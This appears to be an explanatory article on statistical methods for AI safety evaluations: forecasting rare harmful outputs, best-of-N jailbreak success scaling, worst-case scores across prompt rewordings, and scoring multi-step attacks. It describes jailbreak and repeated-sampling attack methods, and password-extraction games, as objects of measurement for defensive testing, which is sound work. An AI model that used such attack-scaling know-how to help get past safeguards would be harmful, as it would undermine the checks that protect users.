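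Evaluators can look for such gaps by changing the setup and checking whether the score rises. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more tokens no longer let a model complete new tasks. A score that has stopped rising is better evidence of a model's ability than one still rising, but it may have stopped because of a time limit or poor memory management. When Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems, AISI said that this did not necessarily show that the model was bad at such attacks. A newer checkpoint of the same model later completed Cooling Tower.

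Evaluators who can afford 299 attempts could use them all in one setup and rule out a 1% success rate there, or use 59 in each of five setups and rule out a 5% success rate in every one. The second plan is usually the better test of a dangerous capability, because a poor setup can hide a success rate far above 5%.

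## Can a small test predict results over thousands or millions of attempts?

A test might use a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, while users send language models billions of prompts a day. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts from users would contain about 100.

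If a test of 1,000 attempts produces no successes, the calculated upper limit still allows for as many as 3,000 successes in a million queries, which is too loose to be a useful prediction. To predict more precisely without running the million queries, evaluators have to extrapolate, assuming that very rare successes follow the same pattern as less rare ones. They can extrapolate to new prompts or to more attempts at the same prompts.

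### A line through the ten highest scores

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly at the AI company Anthropic, developed a method for predicting results on new prompts. Each prompt has an elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the harmful answer on a single attempt. Among a thousand failed attempts, this probability can be one in 100 for one prompt and one in a billion for another, and counting each attempt only as a failure hides that difference. The highest of these probabilities show how close the model came to a harmful answer.

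The method has four steps:

1. Estimate each test prompt's elicitation probability, p, by sampling many answers or by calculating it from the probabilities that the model assigns to words.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and keeps tiny probabilities distinguishable.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
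4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is −(log n + b)/a, which converts back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample. For a broad class of distributions, these values approach one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which gives a straight line at high scores. They justify this choice partly with a rough argument but mainly by how well it fits.

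Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when prompts are ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, one prompt in 10,000 has a probability above 10⁻², and one in 100,000 has a probability above 10⁻¹, or 10%. A test that sampled one answer from each of the 1,000 prompts would have less than a 1% chance of finding a harmful answer.

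Jones and colleagues summarize the risk in three ways. The last column applies each to this example.

| Summary | Formula | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | max pᵢ over n prompts | Elicitation probability of the most dangerous prompt | About 10% for 100,000 prompts |
| Behaviour frequency | Share of prompts with pᵢ > τ | How common it is for a prompt to work more often than a chosen rate τ | 1 in 5.4 million for τ = 50% |
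| Aggregate risk | 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ) | Chance of at least one harmful answer when each of n prompts gets one answer | About 44% for 100,000 prompts |

Worst-query risk matters when an attacker can find a good prompt and reuse it. Aggregate risk matters when even one harmful answer to anyone is a problem, and it can be high even if no prompt works reliably. In the example, aggregate risk reaches 99.7% at a million prompts, although the most dangerous of them would probably work only about a third of the time.

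### How accurate were the forecasts?

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the responses of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models from which Anthropic developed them. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts as the test and another 10,000 to 90,000 to simulate deployment, so they could compare each forecast with the actual result.

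Most of these experiments used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence as p, because a computer can calculate it in a single step. This understates the danger, since the model could give the same information in many other words.

The table compares the method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal distribution to all the test prompts. Errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

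| Forecast | Line through top ten scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The log-normal fit does worse because it depends mostly on ordinary prompts, which provide little information about the most dangerous ones. But an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50.

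The most quoted result is better than this. Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test and deployment sizes, the share was 72%. But with 1,000 test prompts and 90,000 in deployment, almost the same setting, the average error was 1.2 orders of magnitude. If 86% of those forecasts were also within a factor of ten, the rest must have been wrong by a factor of about 300 or more on average.

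For safety, an underestimate is the worse error. The forecasts of worst-query risk were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Even a forecaster who knew the exact probability exceeded by one prompt in n would be too low about 63% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of n prompts exceeds it. Jones and colleagues instead give 50% as the figure for an unbiased method. The method's lower figure suggests that it tends to overestimate. Schwarzer and Niekum trace such a tendency to how the method estimates the rarity of each of the top ten scores, which makes the forecast too high on average when the true tail is straight.

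A smaller experiment by Jones and colleagues was closer to real misuse. They sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of harmful information. Forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. When a deployment prompt worked more than half the time but no test prompt did, the method predicted this in 75% of cases. The probabilities were much higher than in the main experiments, which leaves less room for errors of several orders of magnitude.

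The method performed less well when used to make decisions. With a fixed budget, an evaluator could generate more prompts with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. The forecasts identified the better choice in 63% of 223 cases, compared with 54% for always making the same choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

### Later tests on other models

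Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real users' chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, a forecast from 250 prompts was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude for 2,050 others, a set only about eight times as large. Schwarzer and Niekum chose this example to show a large error, but eight of the 40 sets of prompts in that experiment had larger underestimates.

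Using more test prompts did not reliably improve the forecasts. In a related experiment on one of the models, the deployments were ten times as large as the tests. Forecasts from 1,000 prompts were too low on average, those from 5,000 were about right, and those from 25,000 were too high.

Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error into three main parts. The first is chance variation in the top scores, which affects every model. The second occurs when the tail curves but the method assumes a straight line. The third occurs when the test misses a rare and more dangerous kind of prompt. If one prompt in 10,000 is of this kind, a test of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, while a million queries would contain about 100. If the test contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, and fitting a different curve to the same points would add no information about the rare ones.

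The proposed remedy is to train the model so that its worst behaviour becomes easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. The training needs its own safeguards, because it can make a model more dangerous as well as more predictable. In one run without a constraint on risk, the forecast became more accurate while the highest chance of leaking a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

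Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, address a different weakness, the use of one fixed sentence to stand for all harmful answers. Estimating the probability of any harmful answer can take thousands of samples per prompt. They instead sample from a modified version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it:

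p ≈ (1/k) Σ [P_original(xᵢ) / P_modified(xᵢ)] · h(xᵢ),

where k is the number of answers and h(xᵢ) is 1 if answer xᵢ is harmful and 0 if not. If half of the modified model's answers are harmful, and the original was 5,000 times less likely to give each of those, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. This technique, importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. It requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators usually can't use it on a commercial model.

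Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case for unseen prompts, and found that the forecasts matched the results well. This was much easier than forecasting for a real deployment, because they used 30% of a set of 7,725 prompts to predict the other 70%. The set contained 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and was divided at random, so versions of the same request would have been in both parts.

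### More attempts at the same prompts

An attacker with a fixed list of requests can also try each one many times. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues found that in such attacks −log R falls roughly as a power of N, where R is the share of requests that succeed at least once in N attempts (the any-of-N rate). Evaluators could therefore fit the curve to small values of N and extend it to larger ones. But the curve's steepness varied with the attack, the model and the judge, and the pattern alone did not explain why.

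Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer an explanation and a forecasting method, SABER. They assume that each request has its own fixed success rate and that these rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The any-of-N rate for large N is then approximately

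1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole.

Suppose α is 0.4 and β is 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation. The single-attempt success rate is α/(α + β), or 9%. Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is about 1.69 and 1,000^(−0.4) is about 0.063, so the share of requests that never succeed in 1,000 attempts is 1.69 × 0.063, or 11%. The other 89% succeed at least once. Each further tenfold increase in attempts divides the share that never succeeds by about 2.5.

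The table compares this case with two others that have the same single-attempt rate.

| Attempts per request | α = 0.4, β = 4 | α = 0.2, β = 2 | Every request has the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 33% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | 56% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 72% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 83% | 100% |

A smaller α means that more requests have success rates near zero, so the any-of-N rate approaches 100% more slowly. (Feng and colleagues state the opposite in one passage, but their own formula contradicts it.)

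To make a forecast, they try every request n times and find the α and β that best explain the number of successes on each. The most accurate version of SABER then starts from the any-of-n rate actually observed and uses only α to extend it:

any-of-N rate ≈ 1 − (1 − any-of-n rate) × (n/N)^α.

The test of SABER used 159 harmful requests, three automated attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted how often at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives the error as 1.25, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the twelve results in the main table.

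The comparison method had an average error of 12.04 points. It puts each request's observed success rate, p, into 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where N is the number of attempts, so a request that failed on all 100 attempts is given no chance of succeeding in the next 900. SABER avoids this by using the other requests to estimate how many of the requests with no observed successes have a small but positive success rate.

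SABER is somewhat less accurate than its average error suggests. Six of the twelve true rates were above 97%, which left little room to guess too high. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, the worst by six points. A stronger safeguard would be a harder test because it would leave fewer successes for estimating α.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) tests this kind of forecast more broadly, on coding and maths problems as well as harmful requests, with 10,000 recorded attempts at each. Extending a straight line on logarithmic axes gave poor forecasts, some of them above 100%. An earlier method that fitted a distribution of success rates did better, but its forecasts were consistently too low for large numbers of attempts. The paper's own method also fits a Beta distribution to the counts of successes, but makes more attempts where they are most informative.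 Its forecasts were closest to the true rates.

Forecasts of this kind can change which of two attacks looks more dangerous. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, the attack with the lower success rate on a single attempt overtook the other by 15 attempts. With 1,000 attempts, it succeeded on 93% of requests and the other on 75%. An evaluator who tested only the attack with the higher single-attempt rate would have underestimated the risk from a persistent attacker.

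### Where the assumptions fail

Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and they did not test what happens when this is false. Schwarzer and Niekum tested this in a game where users try to extract a secret password from a model. When the test contained only the mildest kind of attack and the deployment contained the other kinds, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that two collections of prompts can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, because replacing two prompts in a million with far more dangerous ones can greatly change the worst case while barely changing the collection as a whole.

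When Angell and colleagues had another model reword requests without trying to make them more effective, the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, it rose from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Evaluators therefore need to cover the many ways people phrase a request, as well as the right topics.

Developers can make a test more like real use by sampling past conversations or running a small beta test. OpenAI simulates deployment to estimate how common various behaviours are, but according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), these estimates lose precision when the behaviour is rare enough. Past conversations also can't show how people will use an ability that earlier models lacked.

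The forecasts also assume that users don't adapt. In the example above, the best of 100,000 prompts works 10% of the time. An attacker who finds it has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 tries, and can share it with others. Attackers may also refine a prompt until it is far more effective than anything in a random sample. Evaluators can search for such prompts, but Jones and colleagues point out that a search may find prompts too unusual to occur in practice, or miss the dangerous ones.

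Chance can also skew a line fitted to ten points. If the rate at which scores rise with rarity were a third lower or higher than estimated, the forecast for one prompt in 100,000 would be 3% or 23% instead of 10%. The risk of error grows as forecasts extend further beyond the test data. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, but they expect the method to extend to deployments of billions of queries. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, and checking such a forecast directly would be prohibitively expensive.

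Another problem with SABER is that its forecast always approaches 100% as attempts increase, because a Beta distribution gives every request some chance of success. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, about 12% of requests have success rates below 0.1%. A hundred attempts at each are too few to distinguish these from requests that never succeed. If they never do, the true any-of-N rate levels off at 88%. The forecast would then be less than three percentage points too high at 1,000 attempts but 11 points too high at a million, so it can pass every practical check and still overstate the danger at larger numbers of attempts.

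Experiments with many samples do not show how many harmful requests a model would never answer harmfully. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from five open models. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer ranged from 18% for Olmo-3-7B to 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B. For the other 82% of requests, Olmo's chance of giving a harmful answer could be zero or one in 100,000. The automated judge may also have wrongly labeled some answers as harmful, since even a tiny error rate can produce mistakes across 10,000 answers.

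Success rates of zero matter more in tests of capabilities than in tests of refusals. A model that refuses a request usually has some small chance of complying, but a model that lacks the skill for a long cyberattack may fail however often it tries. Neither method can predict how the model would perform with better tools or a larger token budget.

### What a forecast can justify

A forecast above the acceptable level is a good reason to test further or add safeguards, even if no attempt has succeeded yet. The evaluator can check the forecast with little extra work by sampling more answers from the prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities.

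A forecast below the acceptable level is much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a developer will accept a 1% chance of any harmful answer in a million queries, and the forecast is 0.1%. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of aggregate risk were off by a factor of 20 on average. If the 0.1% forecast were too low by that factor, the true chance would be 2%. A larger safety margin would allow for errors of this size, but no fixed margin can account for a kind of prompt that the test missed. A low forecast for a model with refusal training also cannot support an inability argument.

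SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker would need to reach a given success rate, which a developer can compare with how many an attacker could make. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, it predicted that an attack would succeed on 95% of requests after 466 attempts each, and the true number was 484. In another, it predicted 382 and the true number was 320. The required number rises steeply as the target approaches 100%. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, it is about 6,600 attempts for 95% and 370,000 for 99%, so a small error in the success rate can mean a large error in the number of attempts needed.

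Forecasts become more reliable if developers can update them after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in real use and recalculating how long the deployment can continue at low risk. A developer could release a model to a small group, compare the forecast with what those users' prompts produce, and expand access only if the two agree. Developers can't control access this way once they have published the model's weights.

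## How should results be combined across prompts and tasks?

Astra would have scored somewhat differently on another 108 questions like those in ProtocolQA, and repeating the original questions can't remove that uncertainty.

### More attempts or more items

An average score varies for two reasons. A model may solve an item on one attempt and fail on the next, and the evaluator may have happened to pick easy or hard items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. For n independent items with K attempts at each,

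variance of the average = (B + W/K) / n,

where B is the variance between items in their true success rates, and W is the average variance between attempts at the same item. The standard error is the square root of the result. More attempts shrink only W, while more items shrink both terms.

Miller works through a case in which the items' success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so that B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. The formula then gives these standard errors:

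| Items | Attempts per item | Total attempts | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 |

One attempt at each of 1,000 items gives half the standard error of ten attempts at each of 100 items. Even unlimited attempts at those 100 items would leave a standard error of 2.9 points.

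But new items can be expensive to write, especially those that use simulated networks or unpublished lab protocols. If a new item costs c times as much as one attempt, about √(cW/B) attempts per item gives the most precise average for a given budget. In Miller's example, with items at $1,000 and attempts at $10, that is 14 attempts per item. An evaluator who wants an any-of-k rate, or wants to rule out a low success rate on one critical task, may need many more.

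B matters only if the items represent a wider population. If the evaluator cares only about these 100 items, B drops out, and ten attempts at each give a standard error of 1.3 points. NIST notes that the usual formula therefore overstates the uncertainty about a fixed benchmark, and that two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population. B does matter for a threshold for "helping a novice in the laboratory", because that threshold concerns the wider population.

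Miller advises against making the model's answers less random to remove W. With no randomness, a 51% chance of answering a true/false question correctly becomes 100%, and a 49% chance becomes 0%. In his example, this triples B from 1/12 to 1/4. In a second example, it also raises the average score from 67% to 75%.

### Items that succeed or fail together

The formula assumes that evaluators drew each item independently, which is untrue of related items such as several questions about one protocol.

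Clustered standard errors allow for this. If sᵢ is the score on item i and s̄ is the average score, then

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different items in the same group. When scores within groups tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows.

Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 1.34 points and the ordinary error was 0.44, so the questions were about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. MGSM contains 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, which makes it much like a test with ten wordings of every item. Its 2,500 questions were about as informative as 700 independent ones.

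Dangerous-capability tests can have far fewer groups. For example, SRE-Bench's 262 cyber challenges come from 19 programs. If scores on challenges from the same program had a correlation of 0.3, the 262 challenges would provide about as much information as 54 independent ones. With only 19 groups, the clustered standard error is itself a rough estimate.

These methods are decades old, but evaluators often don't use them. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for calculating such errors, notes that most published evaluations still treat a score as an exact measurement.

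### Hierarchical models

Evaluators can also estimate the success rates on all tasks together with a hierarchical model. The model gives each task its own rate but assumes that the rates come from a common distribution, so results on one task inform the estimates for the others. Estimates based on little data move furthest towards the common average, an effect called partial pooling. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software for this, developed at AISI partly for expensive agent tests that yield fewer than 20 results.

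An example from Luettgau and colleagues shows how unequal numbers of items can distort an overall score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions with about 47% accuracy and 6,768 reasoning questions with about 84%. Pooling all the answers gives roughly 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning. The hierarchical estimate is midway between the two domain scores. Of these two overall scores, only the pooled one would exceed a 75% threshold. Averaging the two domain scores would also correct the imbalance, but Luettgau and colleagues consider the standard error of that average unreliable.

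They also object to treating a threshold as a sharp line. If the threshold is 25%, a score of 24.9% is hardly safer than one of 25.1%. A Bayesian analysis can instead give the probability that the true rate is above the threshold. With a uniform prior, 24 successes in 100 independent attempts give a probability of about 44%, and 26 successes give about 62%. A developer could add safeguards whenever this probability exceeds, say, 10%, and would therefore add them in both cases.

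Partial pooling can hide the one task on which a model is unusually dangerous. Suppose the results on other tasks are given the same weight as ten attempts with one success, and the model then succeeds on three of five attempts at a new task. The pooled estimate for the new task is 4/15, or 27%, although the observed rate is 60%. The lower figure is better if the three successes were lucky, but it is misleading if the task really is different from the others. Evaluators should run more attempts at that task to find out which is true before they accept the lower estimate.

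*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), the full version of NIST's guidance, demonstrates a related method, generalized linear mixed models. According to NIST, in tests with 22 language models on three benchmarks, this method gave more precise estimates for the wider population of questions than simpler methods did, but it requires more assumptions. It also estimates how difficult each question is. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, these estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' own difficulty labels. An evaluator who relies on human labels to place tasks just above or below a danger threshold could therefore misplace them.

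### How much does wording matter?

Different wordings of the same item also form a group, and results can vary widely within it. Angell and colleagues found this for harmful requests. In capability tests, Gekker and colleagues warn that changing the code style or adding irrelevant information can meaningfully change a model's success rate, and that misleading variable names can make it much worse at finding flaws in cryptographic code.

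Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, measured the effect of varying the prompt on 18 models. They sorted 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks into the four risk categories in the EU's Code of Practice: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They changed each item's wording, level of formality or framing, asked the model to reconsider its answer, or placed the request in a detailed scenario with a system prompt and background documents.

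The results are safety scores, so higher is better. The average gives the four smaller changes combined the same weight as the scenario. The worst-case score is the average of each item's lowest score across all five versions.

| Model | Average | Worst case | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 | 73.2 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.7 | 65.4 | 18.4 |
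| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.3 | 30.8 | 29.5 |

The drop ranged from about 15 to 37 points across the 18 models. Llama and Gemma have the same average, but Llama's worst case is 14 points lower. Yet the four smaller changes had little effect on average, leaving each model within 3.5 points of its score on the original items. A wording that makes one request more likely to succeed apparently makes another less likely to, so comparing averages would make wording seem hardly to matter.

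Some of the drop is due to chance. Emmerson and colleagues recorded one score per version, and the lowest of five results tends to be below their average even if wording has no effect. A model that gave a safe answer 90% of the time, whatever the wording, would give five safe answers in a row only 59% of the time, so its worst-case score would be 31 points below its average. Asking the original question five times and taking the lowest score would show how much of the drop comes from chance.

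The rewording can also change the request itself. A human rater compared 96 altered items with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm. For harmful manipulation, only half of the items with changed wording or formality did, though that figure comes from 16 items. A single altered version can determine an item's worst-case score, so these errors affect the worst case more than the average.

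### Average, best wording or high quantile

Suppose an evaluator tries 20 wordings of one dangerous task. The model succeeds on 2% of attempts with each of 16 wordings, 20% with each of three, and 60% with the last one. The average success rate is 7.6%, the 90th percentile is 20%, and the maximum is 60%.

The average applies to a user who writes one prompt without knowing which wording works. An attacker who can search for a good prompt and tell when it has worked will eventually find the best one, so the 60% figure is the one to compare with the threshold. It may still be too low, because the attacker can try wordings that the evaluator didn't.

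A high quantile of the scores across prompt wordings is a suitable summary when an attacker has time to try only a limited number of them. The best of m randomly chosen wordings has an even chance of exceeding the quantile at level 0.5^(1/m), which is about the 87th percentile for five wordings and the 97th for 20. An evaluator can therefore choose the quantile by estimating how many wordings the attacker would try.

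Taking the best wording also exaggerates the risk when each wording gets few attempts. If 20 wordings all have a true success rate of 10%, and the evaluator makes ten attempts with each, there is a 77% chance that at least one appears to succeed 30% of the time or more. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the best wording from one set of attempts and measuring its success rate on a new set.

A statistical model can reduce the number of attempts needed. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) estimates the underlying distribution of success rates and separates it from the chance variation in small samples. With five attempts per task, its estimates of the any-of-k rate closely followed those from 80 attempts. The paper also applies this method to prompt templates, treating each one as an item, which gives the distribution across templates that an evaluator needs to estimate a high quantile. Still,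 if a wording works 2% of the time, five attempts with it would usually all fail.

### When strengths cannot offset weaknesses

Averaging over tasks lets a high score on one task make up for a low score on another. This is reasonable if each task contributes separately to the harm. But many attacks require several steps, and doing well at one step doesn't make up for failing at the next.

The dashboard built by Emmerson and colleagues averages scores across benchmarks, which lets strong results compensate for weak ones. In the category that covers chemical and biological weapons, Google's models score 60.9 out of 100 for safety. That is the average of 97.2 on a benchmark of direct requests for harm and 24.6 on one with requests specific enough to be of practical use. These appear to be worst-case scores, but only across the versions of each item, not across benchmarks.

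Two other rules avoid this. Under an "all required" rule, the result depends on the weakest task, and under an "any sufficient" rule, it depends on the strongest. A realistic attack may need both. Suppose there are two routes to the same harm, each with three necessary steps, and the evaluator scores a model's ability at each step from 0 to 100. The score for a route is its lowest step, and the overall score is that of the better route:

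score = maximum over routes of (minimum over steps).

| | Steps of route 1 | Steps of route 2 | Average of all six | Highest step | Better route's weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 90, 80, 5 | 85, 90, 10 | 60 | 90 | 10 |
| Model D | 60, 60, 60 | 5, 5, 5 | 32.5 | 60 | 60 |

Model C looks more dangerous by its average and by its highest score, but each of its routes includes a step it can hardly do. Model D can get an attacker through every step of route 1.

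If the scores are percentage chances of success, the steps are independent, and the attacker gets one try at each, the chances multiply. C has a 7.7% chance on its better route and D has a 21.6% chance. Retries bring the result closer to what the weakest-step rule gives. With ten tries at each step, C's chance rises to 65%, almost exactly its chance of passing the hardest step alone, and D's rises to almost 100%.

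The weakest-step rule can understate the danger when samples are small. If a model's true success rate is 50% on all three steps, and the evaluator makes ten attempts at each, the lowest of the three observed rates will average 37%. Using the upper confidence limit for each step guards against this. The rule also depends on a complete list of routes, because an omitted route may be easier than any the evaluator tested.

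### Help with one missing step

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the abilities a person already has as rungs of a ladder they have already built. An AI model matters if it supplies the missing rungs. The result at each step therefore depends on whichever is better, the person's own ability or the model's help.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Weakest step |
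|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model alone | 30 | 20 | 70 | 20 |
| Insider alone | 90 | 90 | 20 | 20 |
| Insider with the model | 90 | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Novice alone | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Novice with the model | 30 | 20 | 70 | 20 |

The model averages only 40 and can't complete the route alone. It gives the novice little help overall, but it removes the insider's only serious obstacle. An evaluator who applied the weakest-step rule to the model alone would call it incapable and miss the threat from the insider. For this kind of threat, a high score on a single bottleneck step should be enough to reach the threshold.

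Gekker and colleagues recommend concentrating on such bottlenecks, along with the hardest parts of the work and abilities that let an attacker operate at a much larger scale. They advise scoring completion of the whole task when the threat is an AI system acting alone, but consider the average success rate on separate sub-tasks more informative when the concern is a model that assists human attackers. That average can still hide the result for the one sub-task that an attacker needs, so evaluators should also publish the separate results.

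Biology provides some evidence that success at one step may not lead to success at the whole task. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants found that AI had no significant effect on whether they completed a multistage task. The two results are compatible if hands-on skill was the bottleneck. But a trial of this size could have missed a real effect, and it used models from mid-2025.

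### False alarms across many tests

An "any sufficient" rule also makes a false alarm more likely as the number of tests grows. Suppose a developer runs 20 independent tests on a model that has none of the dangerous abilities, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The chance is lower if the tests tend to give false alarms together.

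The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests. Each of the 20 tests then gets a false-alarm rate of 0.25%, which keeps the overall rate just below 5%. But unless the evaluator increases the sample size, a test that would otherwise detect a given dangerous ability 80% of the time detects it only about 37% of the time with the correction.

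The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the expected share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The evaluator calculates a p-value for each test, which is the chance of a result at least that strong if the ability were absent, and ranks the tests from smallest p-value to largest. Each test's cutoff is 5% times its rank, divided by the number of tests. The evaluator finds the last test in the ranking whose p-value is at or below its cutoff, then flags that test and every test ranked before it.

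Suppose an evaluator runs 20 tests. The five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.003, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.04, and the rest are above 0.05. With no correction, the evaluator flags five tests. Benjamini–Hochberg flags four and Bonferroni flags one. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applied Benjamini–Hochberg to its main comparisons and treated the others as exploratory. Evaluators who do the same need to name the main tests beforehand, since the correction depends on how many there are.

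Another approach is to use a hierarchical model, which Luettgau and colleagues argue needs no separate correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates everything at once. Partial pooling pulls extreme results that arise by chance towards the average, but it gives no general guarantee about the rate of false alarms, and it can also hide a real outlier.

A developer that releases a model only if all 20 tests clear it doesn't need to correct for multiple tests to limit mistaken releases. If each test has at most a 5% chance of clearing a model that has the ability in question, a model with even one of the dangerous abilities has at most a 5% chance of release. But if each test clears a safe model 95% of the time and the results are independent, all 20 will clear it only 36% of the time. This reasoning requires a list of tests fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover a group chosen because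 the model failed, such as the 39 challenges that Gemini 2.0 Flash never solved.

### Testing in two stages

Evaluators can reduce both kinds of error by screening for every ability and then retesting only the ones flagged. Google's alert thresholds work similarly.

A test might need 100 attempts to detect a dangerous ability 80% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the evaluator accepts a 20% false-alarm rate in the first stage, 100 attempts will detect the ability about 95% of the time. If the evaluator tests for 20 abilities and the model has none of them, about four tests will raise a false alarm. The evaluator then retests for those four abilities with about 244 new attempts each and a false-alarm rate of 1.25%, which again detects a real ability 95% of the time.

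The two stages together have a 90% chance of catching the ability and keep the overall false-alarm rate just below 5%. They need about 3,000 attempts on average if the model has none of the abilities. Reaching the same error rates in one stage with a Bonferroni correction would take about 5,400. (These figures use the normal approximation, so tests of very rare successes need exact calculations.)

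The second stage needs new attempts, because lucky successes in the first stage may have caused the alarm. New items or wordings are better still, since a leaked answer would produce the same false success if the original item were reused.

*Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a more gradual version, in which the evaluator keeps adding samples until the interval around each estimate is narrow enough. This is safer than stopping as soon as the result looks good, but the stopping point still depends partly on the results. Intervals for a success rate are narrowest near zero, so a run of early failures would end the test sooner than a mixture of successes and failures. Requiring a minimum number of attempts would reduce that problem.

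Requiring several tests to agree also reduces false alarms. If four independent tests each have a 5% false-alarm rate and detect a dangerous ability 80% of the time, a rule that requires at least three alarms has a false-alarm rate of 0.05% and still detects the ability 82% of the time. Real tests of the same skill are rarely independent, and the four behind OpenAI's High rating for biology were not. Three of those four exceeded their thresholds. Gekker and colleagues recommend some overlap between tests so that one lucky or unlucky result carries less weight.

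### A single grade or a profile?

Two proposals from September 2026 differ on whether to combine the results at all. Emmerson and colleagues combine them into a grade from F− to A+, but let users switch between the average and the worst case. Users can also choose how much weight, w, to give a model's general capability:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w,

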